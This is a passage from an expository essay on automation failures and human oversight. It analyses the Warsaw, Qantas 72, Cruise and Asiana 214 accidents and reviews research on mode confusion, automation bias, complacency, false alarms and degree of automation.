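| 15:34:02 | 1,900 m | 132 knots | Reverse thrust reaches its maximum |
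| 15:34:19 | 2,800 m | 72 knots | The aircraft leaves the runway |
| 15:34:22 | 2,890 m | 58 knots | It hits an embankment |

For nine seconds the wings still carried too much of the aircraft's weight to compress both legs. The wheel speed condition did not help, because it also required both sets of wheels. The wheel brakes took effect about four seconds after the left leg registered contact. The investigators thought the tyres had probably been aquaplaning, or sliding on a film of water, from the start, which may explain part of that delay. Three of the four main tyres were also considerably worn.

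The jolt from the right wheels made the crew wrongly believe that both legs were down. The pilot flying pressed the brake pedals, felt no braking and asked the other pilot to help, but neither could override the conditions for the spoilers and reverse thrust. Before touchdown, however, the crew could have spotted the tailwind and broken off the landing, because their instruments displayed the wind and a ground speed well above the airspeed.

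The Polish investigators named the crew's decisions as the cause and said that the aircraft's design had limited the use of its brakes. The delay was still probably decisive. The aircraft decelerated at an average of 2.1 m/s² once it was fully down. At that rate it would have needed about 1,820 m to stop from its speed at first contact, and it had 2,030 m left. This estimate is rough because the water might have made braking less effective at the higher speed.

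The rule may have been partly at fault, because crosswinds and wet runways are ordinary conditions and a designer has to expect pilots to land on one leg first. But so long a delay also required excess speed and nearly twice the permitted tailwind, so "execution failure" fits this accident better than it fits the one at Amsterdam. The investigators recommended that Airbus study a way for crews to use the spoilers and reverse thrust in an emergency whatever the sensors indicated, and that the operating manual include landing distances for higher approach speeds. They did not ask for the rule's conditions to be loosened. An override would have helped at Warsaw, but it would also allow a mistaken pilot to deploy the spoilers in the air.

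### Qantas 72: a faulty rule for rejecting bad data

Both accidents might suggest that a machine needs more sensors and a rule for ignoring the one that disagrees. An Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008 had both. Three separate units measured its angle of attack, and its flight control computers compared the three values. *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), explains how the rule worked:

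1. If the three values agreed, the computers used the average of the first two.
2. If the first or second differed markedly from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds.

This dealt well with a single false value, or spike, but not with two spikes from the same unit 1.2 seconds apart, because the second could get through as the stored value expired. At 37,000 feet the first unit began to send spikes in all its data, and two minutes later the computers pitched the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. No pilot could have prevented the injuries once the command had begun.

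The unit failed first, but the rule was also faulty. It was meant to protect the aircraft if one of the three units failed, and it didn't do so even though the other two were working normally. Using the middle of the three values would have excluded any spike from a single unit. Airbus redesigned the algorithm, and the manufacturer committed to improving the unit's self-tests.

Careful engineering can still leave a fault in the rules. Airbus had reviewed, tested and simulated the system in the early 1990s without finding the problem. The design process had not fully considered how frequent spikes from one unit could affect the system. The ATSB knew of no other case in over 28 million flight hours and judged the risk to be within the certification limits for an event of this severity.

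### The Cruise accident: pulling over with a person under the car

A driverless car also acts on proxies, but software infers many of them from camera, radar and laser data. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had programmed its cars to pull out of traffic after many kinds of collision. The rule is sensible after a minor crash, because a stationary car can cause another.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty, self-driving Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over with the woman underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7 miles per hour, before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries. Exponent, an engineering firm that reviewed the accident for the company's lawyers, found that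 a side camera had her legs in view but that the software was not tracking her.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The department said Cruise had first shown it a video that ended before the car pulled over, but Cruise disputed this. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, later fined the company $1.5 million for crash reports that left out the dragging.

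In November 2023 Cruise recalled the collision software on all 950 of its cars. It acknowledged in its recall report to the federal regulator that a car might pull over when it should stay still, for instance after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in front of it. The company estimated that a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

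The misclassified impact was a false reading, so this was partly an execution failure. But the rule also let the car move without establishing where the pedestrian was, and anyone designing a collision response for city driving should expect to need that check. Cruise changed the software so that the car would stay still in such a case. The stricter condition makes it more likely that a car will stay put when it should clear the road, and Waymo's driverless cars later obstructed traffic this way during a power cut in San Francisco.

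## When operators misread what the automation is doing

The trouble at Amsterdam began with a false height reading, but the pilots also failed to react when their displays showed the landing mode. Crews can also lose track of a mode when every sensor works and the software works as designed.

Rosenkrans (2008), writing about airliners' flight guidance systems, quotes a definition of mode confusion that includes both mistaking which mode is active and poorly understanding how a mode behaves. A clearer display helps with the first problem but does much less for a pilot who reads the mode's name correctly and doesn't know what the mode does.

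To collect examples, Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline. Of the 135 who replied, two-thirds agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes or features they did not understand. The incidents the pilots described are more informative than these percentages, which may be too high because pilots with a surprise to report had more reason to reply.

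Some of the difficulty comes from the number of modes. A crew can descend by giving the flight management system a path to follow, choosing a fixed vertical speed, or using "level change", which takes the aircraft to a selected altitude. Ten reports concerned the number of methods available for one task. Pilots tended to settle on a few they knew, so two pilots with different habits could find it hard to check each other.

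The automation also changes modes without anyone pressing a button, as it did in 28 reports. This happened most often when the aircraft was climbing or descending too steeply to keep its speed within limits. The autopilot then switches from the vertical speed the pilot chose to level change, and the rate of climb or descent can change dramatically.

The same control can also do different things in different modes. In level change, the altitude the pilot dials into the panel is a target, but when the aircraft is following a programmed path, it is a limit. In that mode, a crew who forget to dial in a lower altitude will fly past the point where the descent should have begun, still at cruising height and losing speed.

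Weak feedback makes all of this harder to notice. The modes appear at the top of the main screen, some targets on the panel, and others on the pages of a separate keyboard unit. In one incident, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew did not update the cruising altitude in the computer. When they reached the point where descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 to 190 knots while they worked out why. Once they started the descent, the computer commanded 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

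### Asiana 214: an autothrottle that stopped controlling speed

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 from Seoul hit a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died. The weather was clear, and the autothrottle had worked as Boeing designed it to. The NTSB's report on the crash is *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), and the aviation writer James Albright reproduces its timeline and interviews at length.

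The pilot flying, an Airbus A320 captain retraining on the 777, had 33 hours on the type, according to AIN's *Asiana 214*. The pilot monitoring was on his first flight as an instructor. The radio signal for the glide path was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent by eye, using a row of lights beside the runway. Air traffic control had asked them to hold 180 knots until five miles out. At that point they were still fast and about 400 feet too high.

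To descend more steeply, the pilot flying selected *flight level change*, the 777's version of level change. In this mode, the aircraft climbs or descends to the altitude set on the panel. The autopilot controls speed by raising or lowering the nose, and the autothrottle only supplies thrust for the climb or descent. The crew had set 3,000 feet, the altitude they would climb to if they had to break off the landing. The aircraft was at about 1,550 feet, so it began to climb.

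The pilot flying disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. If a pilot moves the levers by hand in flight level change, the autothrottle goes into a mode called HOLD. In this mode, the autothrottle cuts power to the motors that move the levers, so the levers stay where the pilot leaves them. With the autopilot off as well, only the pilot was now controlling the speed.

| Time | Event |
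|---|---|
| 11:26:26 | Flight level change engages at 172 knots, and the autothrottle leaves its speed mode |
| 11:26:29 | The pilot flying disconnects the autopilot |
| 11:26:33 | The thrust levers reach idle, and the autothrottle changes to HOLD |
| 11:26:43 | The crew switches off one of the two flight directors |
| 11:27:15 | The aircraft passes 500 feet at 137 knots, its target speed, with the engines still at idle |
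| 11:27:31 | It passes 219 feet at 122 knots |
| 11:27:39 | A low-speed alert sounds at 124 feet and 114 knots |
| 11:27:43 | The pilot monitoring pushes the thrust levers forward |
| 11:27:46 | The stick shaker starts at about 39 feet, and the speed falls to 103 knots |
| 11:27:50 | The aircraft hits the seawall |

The crew came close to avoiding the crash by chance. On visual approaches, Asiana's pilots had an informal habit of switching both flight directors off and then switching the pilot monitoring's back on. With the autopilot disconnected, having both off at the same time resets the autothrottle to its speed mode, in which it would have held 137 knots. This crew switched off only one, so the autothrottle did not reset. The NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a presentation by one of the investigators, notes that Boeing's 777 manuals did not mention the reset.

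At 500 feet, a glance at the speed would have reassured the crew, because the slowing aircraft was passing through its target speed. But it was sinking at 1,200 feet per minute, when about 700 would have kept it on the right path, and Asiana's procedures required the crew to break off the approach. The low-speed alert came too late because its designers had meant it for cruising flight, when a crew has height to spare. The investigators found that the aircraft would probably have cleared the seawall if the crew had begun to climb when the alert sounded, 11 seconds before impact.

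The annunciator had shown the change from THR, for thrust, to HOLD, with a green box around the new word for ten seconds. None of the three pilots in the cockpit remembered seeing the change. The pilot flying also misunderstood the autothrottle. He told investigators that it would always maintain the selected speed while it was on, and would take over again once a pilot let go of the levers. He had expected it to add thrust by itself if the aircraft became too slow, as on the Airbus he used to fly.

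Other pilots shared his view. The investigators asked four of Asiana's instructors what would happen if a pilot pulled back the levers in flight level change. Two correctly said that the autothrottle would go into HOLD and stay there until the pilot chose another mode, one thought it would stay in speed mode, and one did not know. A ground instructor had told the pilot flying that the autothrottle had failed to maintain speed for him three times, and had called this an "anomaly". HindSight (2014), an aviation safety magazine, reports that many of the 777 pilots interviewed had not realised that the autothrottle could go dormant.

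The HOLD rule makes sense in an ordinary descent, when the autopilot controls speed by raising or lowering the nose and the engines can stay at idle. It leaves a gap when the pilot disconnects the autopilot. According to an article from Informa Markets, an autothrottle that a pilot has disconnected will become active again and add thrust if the aircraft gets too slow, but one that is still connected and in HOLD will not. Boeing had known since at least 2010 that this could mislead an expert, because that year an FAA test pilot with 500 hours on the 777 was alarmed to see the same behaviour in a 787. Boeing added clearer guidance to the 787's manuals but left the 777's unchanged. Judged by what the designers had good reason to expect, the rule was faulty by 2013. The NTSB named the crew's handling of the approach as the probable cause and listed the complexity of the system, which manuals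 and training described poorly, as a contributing factor.

Silva and Hansman's *Divergence Between the Human State Assumption and Actual Aircraft System State* (2016) analyses eleven accidents in which the crew's understanding of the aircraft differed from its real state. Eight involved autothrottle modes, and in the other three the crew flew a controllable aircraft into the ground. The sample includes only accidents that involved mode confusion, so the figures can't show how much it contributes to accidents in general. Time is critical in such cases. At San Francisco, the crew's misunderstanding began when HOLD engaged. The pilot monitoring noticed the low speed about a minute later, at around 200 feet, and pushed the levers forward 11 seconds after that, seven seconds before impact.

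### Modelling the autothrottle and the pilot

Engineers can look for such traps before an aircraft flies. They describe the automation as a *state machine*, a set of states with a table that gives the next state for every event. They then write a second state machine for what the pilot believes, feed both the same events, and look for combinations of states that don't match.

A simplified version of the 777's autothrottle has three modes. In SPD it controls speed, in THR it sets thrust for a climb or descent, and in HOLD it doesn't move the levers. An imaginary pilot knows about SPD and THR but has never heard of HOLD. Like the pilot flying at San Francisco, this pilot believes the autothrottle goes back to controlling speed when a pilot lets go of the levers.

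| Event | Autothrottle in SPD | Autothrottle in THR | Autothrottle in HOLD | Pilot believes SPD | Pilot believes THR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot selects flight level change | THR | THR | HOLD | THR | THR |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | SPD | SPD | SPD | SPD | SPD |
| Pilot moves the levers by hand and lets go | SPD | HOLD | HOLD | SPD | SPD |
| Levers reach idle by themselves in a descent | SPD | HOLD | HOLD | SPD | THR |
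| Both flight directors are off, with the autopilot disconnected | SPD | SPD | SPD | SPD | SPD |

Each entry is the state after the event. With three modes and two beliefs, there are six possible pairs. The search starts from a pair in which both sides agree and follows every event from every new pair it finds:

1. From SPD with a belief in SPD, only flight level change has any effect. It leads to THR with a belief in THR, so the two still agree.
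2. From there, selecting vertical speed or switching off both flight directors leads back to the start. Moving the levers by hand leads to HOLD with a belief in SPD. If the levers reach idle by themselves, the result is HOLD with a belief in THR.
3. From these two pairs, every event leads to a pair that is already on the list, so the search is complete.

The search has found four of the six pairs of actual and believed mode, and in two of them the pilot is wrong. In the shortest sequence that leaves the autothrottle in HOLD while the pilot believes it is in SPD, the pilot selects flight level change and then moves the thrust levers. The Asiana crew did both within eight seconds.

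In ordinary descents, a pilot sometimes believes the autothrottle is in THR when it is in HOLD. This does no harm while the autopilot is controlling speed by raising or lowering the nose. A useful search therefore has to look for a narrower condition than disagreement, such as "the autothrottle is in HOLD, the autopilot is off, and the pilot is relying on the autothrottle for speed". To test for this, the model has to record whether the autopilot is on, which doubles the number of pairs to 12. Adding the two flight director switches raises it to 48. A full autopilot has far too many combinations to check by hand.

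A *model checker* is a program that carries out this search automatically. The engineer supplies the two state machines and a condition that should never occur. The program explores every reachable state and, if it finds the forbidden condition, prints the sequence of events that led there. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, used one to reproduce a real conflict between a crew and the autopilot of an MD-88 airliner. When the autopilot started to level off at the assigned altitude, its altitude mode was no longer armed. A pilot then adjusted the vertical speed, which cancelled the levelling off. Because the altitude mode was not armed, the aircraft climbed past the assigned altitude.

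Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a related test that starts from the operator's task. They first list the machine states that the operator must tell apart because they require different actions. They then check whether the display and the manual give enough information to distinguish those states. If the same action with the same display can lead to two results that differ in a way that matters to the task, the interface is inadequate, however attentive the operator is.

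The 777 would pass that test for HOLD because the word appears on the annunciator. The method can establish that the information is there, but it cannot predict whether a busy pilot will read it, which is a serious limit. It also does not give the probability of the sequences it finds. An engineer using it has to guess what pilots believe. Four Asiana instructors gave three different answers about the same event, and a model checker given the correct answer would have found no problem.

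The model can still be used to compare repairs. If the pilot knows about HOLD and the events that lead to it, and notices each event, both disagreements disappear. At San Francisco the pilot flying did not announce flight level change, and the pilot monitoring, who was probably attending to the flaps, did not notice it. A pilot who misses that step will still believe the autothrottle is in SPD when it reaches HOLD, even with perfect knowledge of the modes. A change to the autothrottle, such as making it return to SPD whenever a pilot lets go of the levers with the autopilot off, would remove the trap for both pilots, but it could also move the levers when a pilot wanted them to stay put.

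### Poor knowledge or poor display

Researchers have attributed mode confusion both to gaps in pilots' knowledge of the modes and to information the cockpit doesn't show. Good evidence supports each explanation.

In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe tested airline pilots' knowledge directly. They gave the pilots short written accounts of automation that had worked properly but still surprised its crew, and asked why each surprise had happened. Of 202 questionnaires, 178 were complete enough to use. Every pilot answered the question about the turn after take-off, and half answered each of the other questions.

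| What the aircraft did | Pilots whose explanations were all acceptable |
|---|---|
| Flew through the radio beam aligned with the runway after a sharp turn towards it | 83% |
| Kept climbing after the crew selected a lower altitude while it was levelling off | 49% |
| Flew straight ahead after take-off when the pilot had selected a turn | 48% |
| Did not join the approach to a new runway that the crew had entered | 29% |
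| Missed an altitude restriction on a programmed descent | 21% |

Pilots did best on the event in which the aircraft turns too late and overshoots, which can also happen when flying by hand. They did worst when the answer depended on calculations inside the flight management computer. Flight hours, years of experience and the source of a pilot's training did not predict the score, which suggests that pilots don't simply pick up the missing knowledge on the job. The questionnaire had no displays and no time pressure, so it can't show how often gaps in knowledge cause trouble in flight.

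Sarter and Woods found similar evidence when they watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300 during 15 simulator sessions. The crews mastered the basics in the early sessions, but in the later ones they still had trouble with how the parts of the system worked together. For example, a pilot could describe what the autothrottle does in a normal take-off but be unable to apply this to an abandoned one. Their survey does suggest that some experience helps. Of the pilots who had flown a computerised cockpit before, 11% agreed that there were modes or features they did not understand, compared with 54% of those who had not, although the experienced group included only 19 pilots.

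The best evidence about displays comes from an eye-tracking experiment by Boeing, NASA, and Sarter and Christopher Wickens at the University of Illinois, described in *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000). Ten captains and ten first officers who flew the Boeing 747-400 for two US airlines each made a one-hour simulator flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles, with an experimenter as the other pilot. The flight included a change of runway, instructions that took the aircraft off its programmed path, and new speed and altitude restrictions, so the pilots had to keep changing modes. The researchers also made the annunciator display a false pitch mode twice and a false autothrottle mode once, to see whether the pilots noticed. Afterwards they tested each pilot's understanding of the automation.

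Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens reported in 2007 that the pilots watched basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, much more than the mode indications. They often did not check that a mode they had selected was active, and they often missed changes that the automation made by itself. Sometimes they looked at a mode indication without working out what it meant for the aircraft. The researchers attributed these lapses to displays that made the automation hard to observe and to gaps in the pilots' understanding. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* cites the experiment as evidence that looking at an indication does not guarantee understanding it, and adds that operators can be aware of information they have not looked at directly.

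Part of the problem is that the annunciator is usually at the edge of a pilot's vision, but its text is too small to read without looking directly at it. The text also doesn't make it easy to tell which system is controlling the speed. In a simulator test with 19 pilots and aerospace engineers, moving the annunciations up to the panel where pilots select the modes shortened the average time participants' eyes rested on them. Shorter looks may mean that the text was easier to take in, but they don't prove that people understood it better.

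The two explanations overlap. Pilots learn how a system behaves partly by watching it, so they learn little about it from a display that hides why the mode changed. Mumaw argued that pilots flying on the line see too little of the system's state to infer how it works and have no teacher to ask. Mumaw also criticised conversion training for teaching pilots how to operate the automation but neglecting why and when to use each mode. Pilots need to know how the system behaves to decide where to look. A pilot who doesn't know that moving the levers can change the mode has no particular reason to check the annunciator afterwards.

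*Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) compares two theories of why automation surprises pilots in everyday flying. It uses questionnaires from 200 airline pilots, recruited mainly in the Netherlands, of whom 180 described their most recent automation surprise. One theory attributes surprises to complacency and too much trust in the automation. The other holds that pilots fit what they see into their current understanding until the mismatch becomes too large, so the main cause is a lack of knowledge about how the automation behaves in that situation. The survey seems at first to favour the second theory.

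The researchers concluded that their data fitted the second theory. In 59% of cases the surprise had not reduced the pilot's trust in the automation, and 89% of the pilots who answered the question had discovered the problem themselves, without help from an alert or a colleague. But the researchers had asked pilots about the last time they exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", which favours surprises that pilots noticed themselves.

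The answers about causes are weaker evidence than they look. Pilots could name several causes for each surprise, and they named a system malfunction in 63% of the 180 surprises. The researchers counted this as a lack of understanding because real malfunctions are rare in certified aircraft. That may often be right, but the survey could not check it. They also report that too much trust played a part in only 12% of cases, compared with 19% for lack of knowledge about aircraft systems. But the 12% is a share of all 315 causes named. The 38 mentions of too much trust come to 21% of the surprises. If the 19% is already a share of surprises, the two causes were about equally common.

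*Automation surprise*, by De Boer and Hurts, estimates from the same survey that a pilot experiences about three surprises a year and that they rarely have serious consequences like those of Asiana 214. About 90% of the reported surprises did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one led to damage. These figures depend on volunteers' memories and leave out every case in which a pilot was wrong about the mode and never found out.

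## Why people who supervise automation miss its failures

Researchers count the failures that people miss altogether by planting failures in a simulator, so that the researchers know what went wrong and when. They have done this since the early 1990s, at first with students and pilots and more recently with doctors checking advice from language models.

Researchers attribute missed failures to complacency, automation bias or distrust. A complacent operator checks too little, and one with automation bias trusts the machine's advice, or the absence of a warning, over other evidence. A distrustful operator has heard so many false alarms that they no longer respond to a true one. In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on automation *misuse* and neglect of it *disuse*. They blamed disuse largely on false alarms.

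Each explanation predicts trouble in different conditions.

| | Complacency | Automation bias | Distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to expect a miss | The automation has run steadily for a while and the operator has other work | The machine gives a wrong instruction or fails to give a prompt | The alarm has often sounded for nothing |
| What the operator does | Rarely checks | Acts on the advice, or waits for a prompt, without weighing the other evidence | Ignores the alarm, responds late or switches it off |
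| Likely effect of more reliable automation | Even less checking | Fewer wrong instructions, but less resistance to each one | More trust in the alarm |

The last row is awkward for designers, because an improvement that cures distrust can make complacency worse.

### Steady automation and a busy operator

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of complacency. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. The routine's detection rate stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for the others.

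After about 20 minutes, people whose automated routine had constant reliability were much worse at detecting its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. When monitoring was the only task, the difference disappeared and people caught nearly every failure. So the participants could spot the failures, but they stopped looking often enough when they had other work to do. High reliability can't be the whole explanation, since the constant group included people whose routine had low reliability throughout. The regular changes in reliability may have reminded the other group to look.

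"Complacency" may not be a fair word for this. An operator with three tasks has to neglect something, and it is sensible to neglect the one a machine is already doing. To show that someone checked too little, a researcher needs a standard for how often they should have checked, and a missed failure alone doesn't provide one.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also argued that complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention. People may miss a problem even when they look in the right place, as eye tracking of pilots and their mode displays has shown.

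### Wrong advice and missing advice

Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not report it. In a *commission error*, a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in an experiment they published in 1999. Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever they passed a waypoint on a map, and responded to gauges that entered a red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another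 six.

| Average per person | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the six events the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

People with the automated aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, compared with 3% for people without the aid. They also followed 65% of its wrong instructions. Only one of them followed none of the six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six.

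Excessive trust does not explain these results well, because the students underrated the aid. They thought it announced about 81% of events and gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure for both was 94%. They still followed its instructions, even with an accurate gauge on the same screen. Saving effort is a more plausible motive, although the students with the aid did not find the work any easier or steer any better.

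The aid still raised the students' total score. With it, they gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. At those rates, it would have kept raising the total unless it failed on about one event in five or more. But the total counts every event equally, and in a cockpit one missed event can matter more than all the others.

Students in a laboratory have little at stake, so the same researchers also tested airline pilots. *Automation Bias*, a 1998 paper by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, describes simulated flights by pilots used to computerised cockpits. During one flight, an automated message falsely reported an engine fire. Every pilot who received it shut the engine down, although in interviews the same pilots insisted that they would respond to such a message only by reducing the engine to idle.

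The pilots' choice may have been defensible, because shutting down a healthy engine is a smaller mistake than leaving a burning one running. Their memories are more troubling, because when they explained their decisions, they tended to recall other signs of fire that the simulator had never shown them. A crew member with such a memory would sincerely tell an investigator that they had checked.

The researchers also told some pilots that they would have to account for their performance, which made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But the experimenters could not assign that feeling at random, so this may only mean that careful people feel accountable. In later experiments with students and professional pilots, crews of two showed the same bias as people working alone.

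### The arithmetic of rare faults

False alarms cause distrust even when the alarm is accurate by ordinary standards. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of faults and sounds falsely in only 1% of normal cases, and that one case in 10,000 involves a fault. A million cases then contain 100 faults and 999,900 normal cases. The alarm sounds for 99 of the faults and for 9,999 of the normal cases, so it is right 99 times out of 10,098. By Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause after an observation:

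P(fault | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0098

When faults are rare enough, an alarm that seems 99% accurate can be wrong about 99% of the time it sounds. Reducing the rate of false alarms would help far more than detecting every fault, which would add only one correct alarm for every 99 it already gives.

| False alarms in normal cases | Alarms per million cases | Share of alarms that are right |
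|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,098 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,099 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 199 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 109 | 91% |

A stricter alarm gives fewer false alarms but misses more faults, a trade-off like the one in setting the conditions for raising spoilers. Parasuraman and Riley complained that designers often choose this balance without considering how rare the fault is. They used the term *abuse* for automating a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, and warned that it promotes both misuse and disuse.

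Ignoring an alarm that is usually false can be the right policy. Suppose the alarm monitors pumps, an inspection takes an hour, and a breakdown that an inspection would have prevented takes 50 hours to repair. Per million cases, inspecting a pump after every alarm takes 10,098 hours and avoids 99 × 50 = 4,950 hours of repairs. An engineer who ignores the alarm therefore saves more than 5,000 hours, but 99 pumps break down after a warning. An investigator's file on one of those breakdowns will show that the alarm sounded and the engineer did nothing, but it won't include the 9,999 false alarms, so the engineer will look negligent.

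Responding to the alarm described above is worthwhile if an ignored fault would do more than about 102 times as much harm as a response, as a catastrophic fault could. Breaking off a landing uses some fuel and takes a few minutes, while hitting a hillside can kill everyone on board, so a pilot should obey a ground proximity warning even if nearly all such warnings are false. But people learn from what usually happens, and there is a 61% chance that an operator's first 50 alarms will all be false. That operator would have no experience of the harm that can follow from ignoring a true one.

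A quick check is often better than either obeying or ignoring the alarm. Suppose a second instrument has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent. It confirms 98 of the 99 true alarms and wrongly confirms 100 of the 9,999 false ones, so a confirmed alarm is right about half the time. If the second instrument shows nothing, the chance of a fault falls to about one in 9,900. Crews therefore have good reason to verify a warning before they act if they have time, though pilots close to the ground may not.

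The same figures help explain why people rely on an alarm's silence. In the million cases, the alarm stays silent 989,902 times, and only one of those cases involves a fault. An operator who checks the instruments anyway will almost always find nothing. Operators naturally respond by checking less, which leaves nobody to catch the one fault the alarm misses.

### Whether more automation makes failures worse

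Engineers more often have to decide how much to automate than whether to automate at all. A system can gather information, analyse it, recommend a decision or carry the decision out, and it can do more or less of the work at each stage. Researchers describe this combination as the *degree of automation*, which is higher when the system does more of the work and when it takes over later stages.

Christopher Wickens coined the term *lumberjack effect* for the idea that a higher degree of automation improves routine work but makes failures worse, just as a taller tree falls harder. In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues tested the idea in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. As the degree of automation rose, workload fell and routine performance improved, but people became less aware of the situation and performed worse when the automation failed.

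In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning questioned whether this applies to professionals. Only four of the 18 experiments included anyone other than students, and one of those four gave military staff a task outside their expertise. The researchers collected the results of these four, added an experiment of their own, and found that most of the correlations between the degree of automation and performance, workload or awareness were zero.

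Their table is weaker evidence against the lumberjack effect than it first appears. The effect's distinctive prediction is about performance after the automation fails, and only one of the five experiments has an entry for that. That experiment tested 20 air traffic controllers who used an aid for detecting conflicts between aircraft, and its entry is zero. Endsley points out that these controllers tended to do better without the aid than with it when it was unreliable (p = 0.14). A difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in seven if the aid had no effect, so it doesn't settle the matter.

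Jamieson and Skraaning published their own experiment in full in 2020. Eight crews of three professional operators worked in a realistic simulator of a nuclear plant's control room, where a computer carried out operating procedures at four degrees of automation. Each scenario had the same structure:

1. For about half an hour the crew tested the pressure relief system by opening and closing 16 pilot valves. One of them failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The crew could solve the problem by closing a block valve.
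2. A disturbance elsewhere in the plant made the relief system operate again, and the crew had to close the block valve quickly to prevent a loss of coolant.
3. The reactor shut down automatically, which exposed the stuck valve once more.

The degree of automation had no systematic effect on how fast or how well the crews responded. Their awareness of the situation improved as the automation increased, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. But with more automation, the operators felt more out of touch with the plant and rated their cooperation with the machine lower.

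Wickens and colleagues criticised the experiment in 2020. Endsley repeated most of their objections in 2024 and added others. Jamieson and Skraaning replied to both critiques.

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| Eight crews are too few to reveal a difference | Two more scenarios from the same series gave the test much more statistical power, and there was still no effect on response time (p = 0.78) or performance (p = 0.70) |
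| A valve failed, rather than the automation | Automation also fails when the equipment it depends on fails; Endsley agrees with them here |
| After the first stuck valve, the crews expected another | The order of conditions was random, and many crews still did not find the solution or did not use it again |
| The awareness questionnaire was unvalidated, and crews filled it in only after the scenario had ended | Nobody has sufficiently validated any such measure for process control, and the valve problem recurred throughout the scenario |
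| The crews followed a checklist with no competing tasks | They had to watch the whole plant while several problems developed at once |
| The operators' own ratings fit the lumberjack effect | Unfamiliar automation or a dislike of it could also explain low ratings |

The replies about sample size and competing tasks are both fairly strong, but the nuclear experiment has another limit. It tested how well crews diagnose a problem more than whether they notice one, and noticing is what complacency ought to impair. The stuck valve prevented the next step of the procedure, so the automation could not proceed, and a crew would presumably notice that it had stopped. At Amsterdam, by contrast, the autothrottle held the engines at idle during a descent in which idle thrust looked normal.

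Endsley also reviewed a list of 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents, and judged that in 58% of them the crew had lost track of what was happening. This is good evidence that experienced pilots can lose track of automation outside the laboratory. It cannot show that a higher degree of automation makes this more likely, because the list omits flights on which the automation caused no trouble and does not compare degrees of automation.

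Laboratory experiments may overstate or understate how often professionals miss automation failures. Shayne Loft, a psychologist at the University of Western Australia, observes that most experiments, including Loft's own, insert failures at random, so participants can learn only how often the automation fails. Professionals in aviation and defence also learn when it is likely to fail, and can pay more attention at those times. This would make students in experiments perform worse than professionals. But experimenters usually plant several failures in one session, and people detect later failures better than the first. An airline pilot may meet a given failure only once in a career.

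Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that "degree of automation" is a useful quantity. They cite the 2013 working group on flight deck automation, which found that several airlines had started with rigid definitions of automation levels and then abandoned them. Pilots switch the autopilot, flight director, autothrottle and flight management system on and off in many combinations, which cannot be ranked on a single scale. This is a practical objection to using the lumberjack effect as a design rule, even if the effect is real. The effect has reasonable support for students who perform several simple tasks at once, but there are too few experiments on professionals in complex systems to confirm it or rule it out for them.

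### Doctors who check AI advice

Doctors who consult a language model and people who approve an AI agent's requests are in a position like that of Skitka's students, because the advice is usually right and they have other evidence to check it against. The recent trials on doctors confirm the older findings about commission errors. They are less informative about complacency, because most of them are short and complacency develops over long periods of reliable service.

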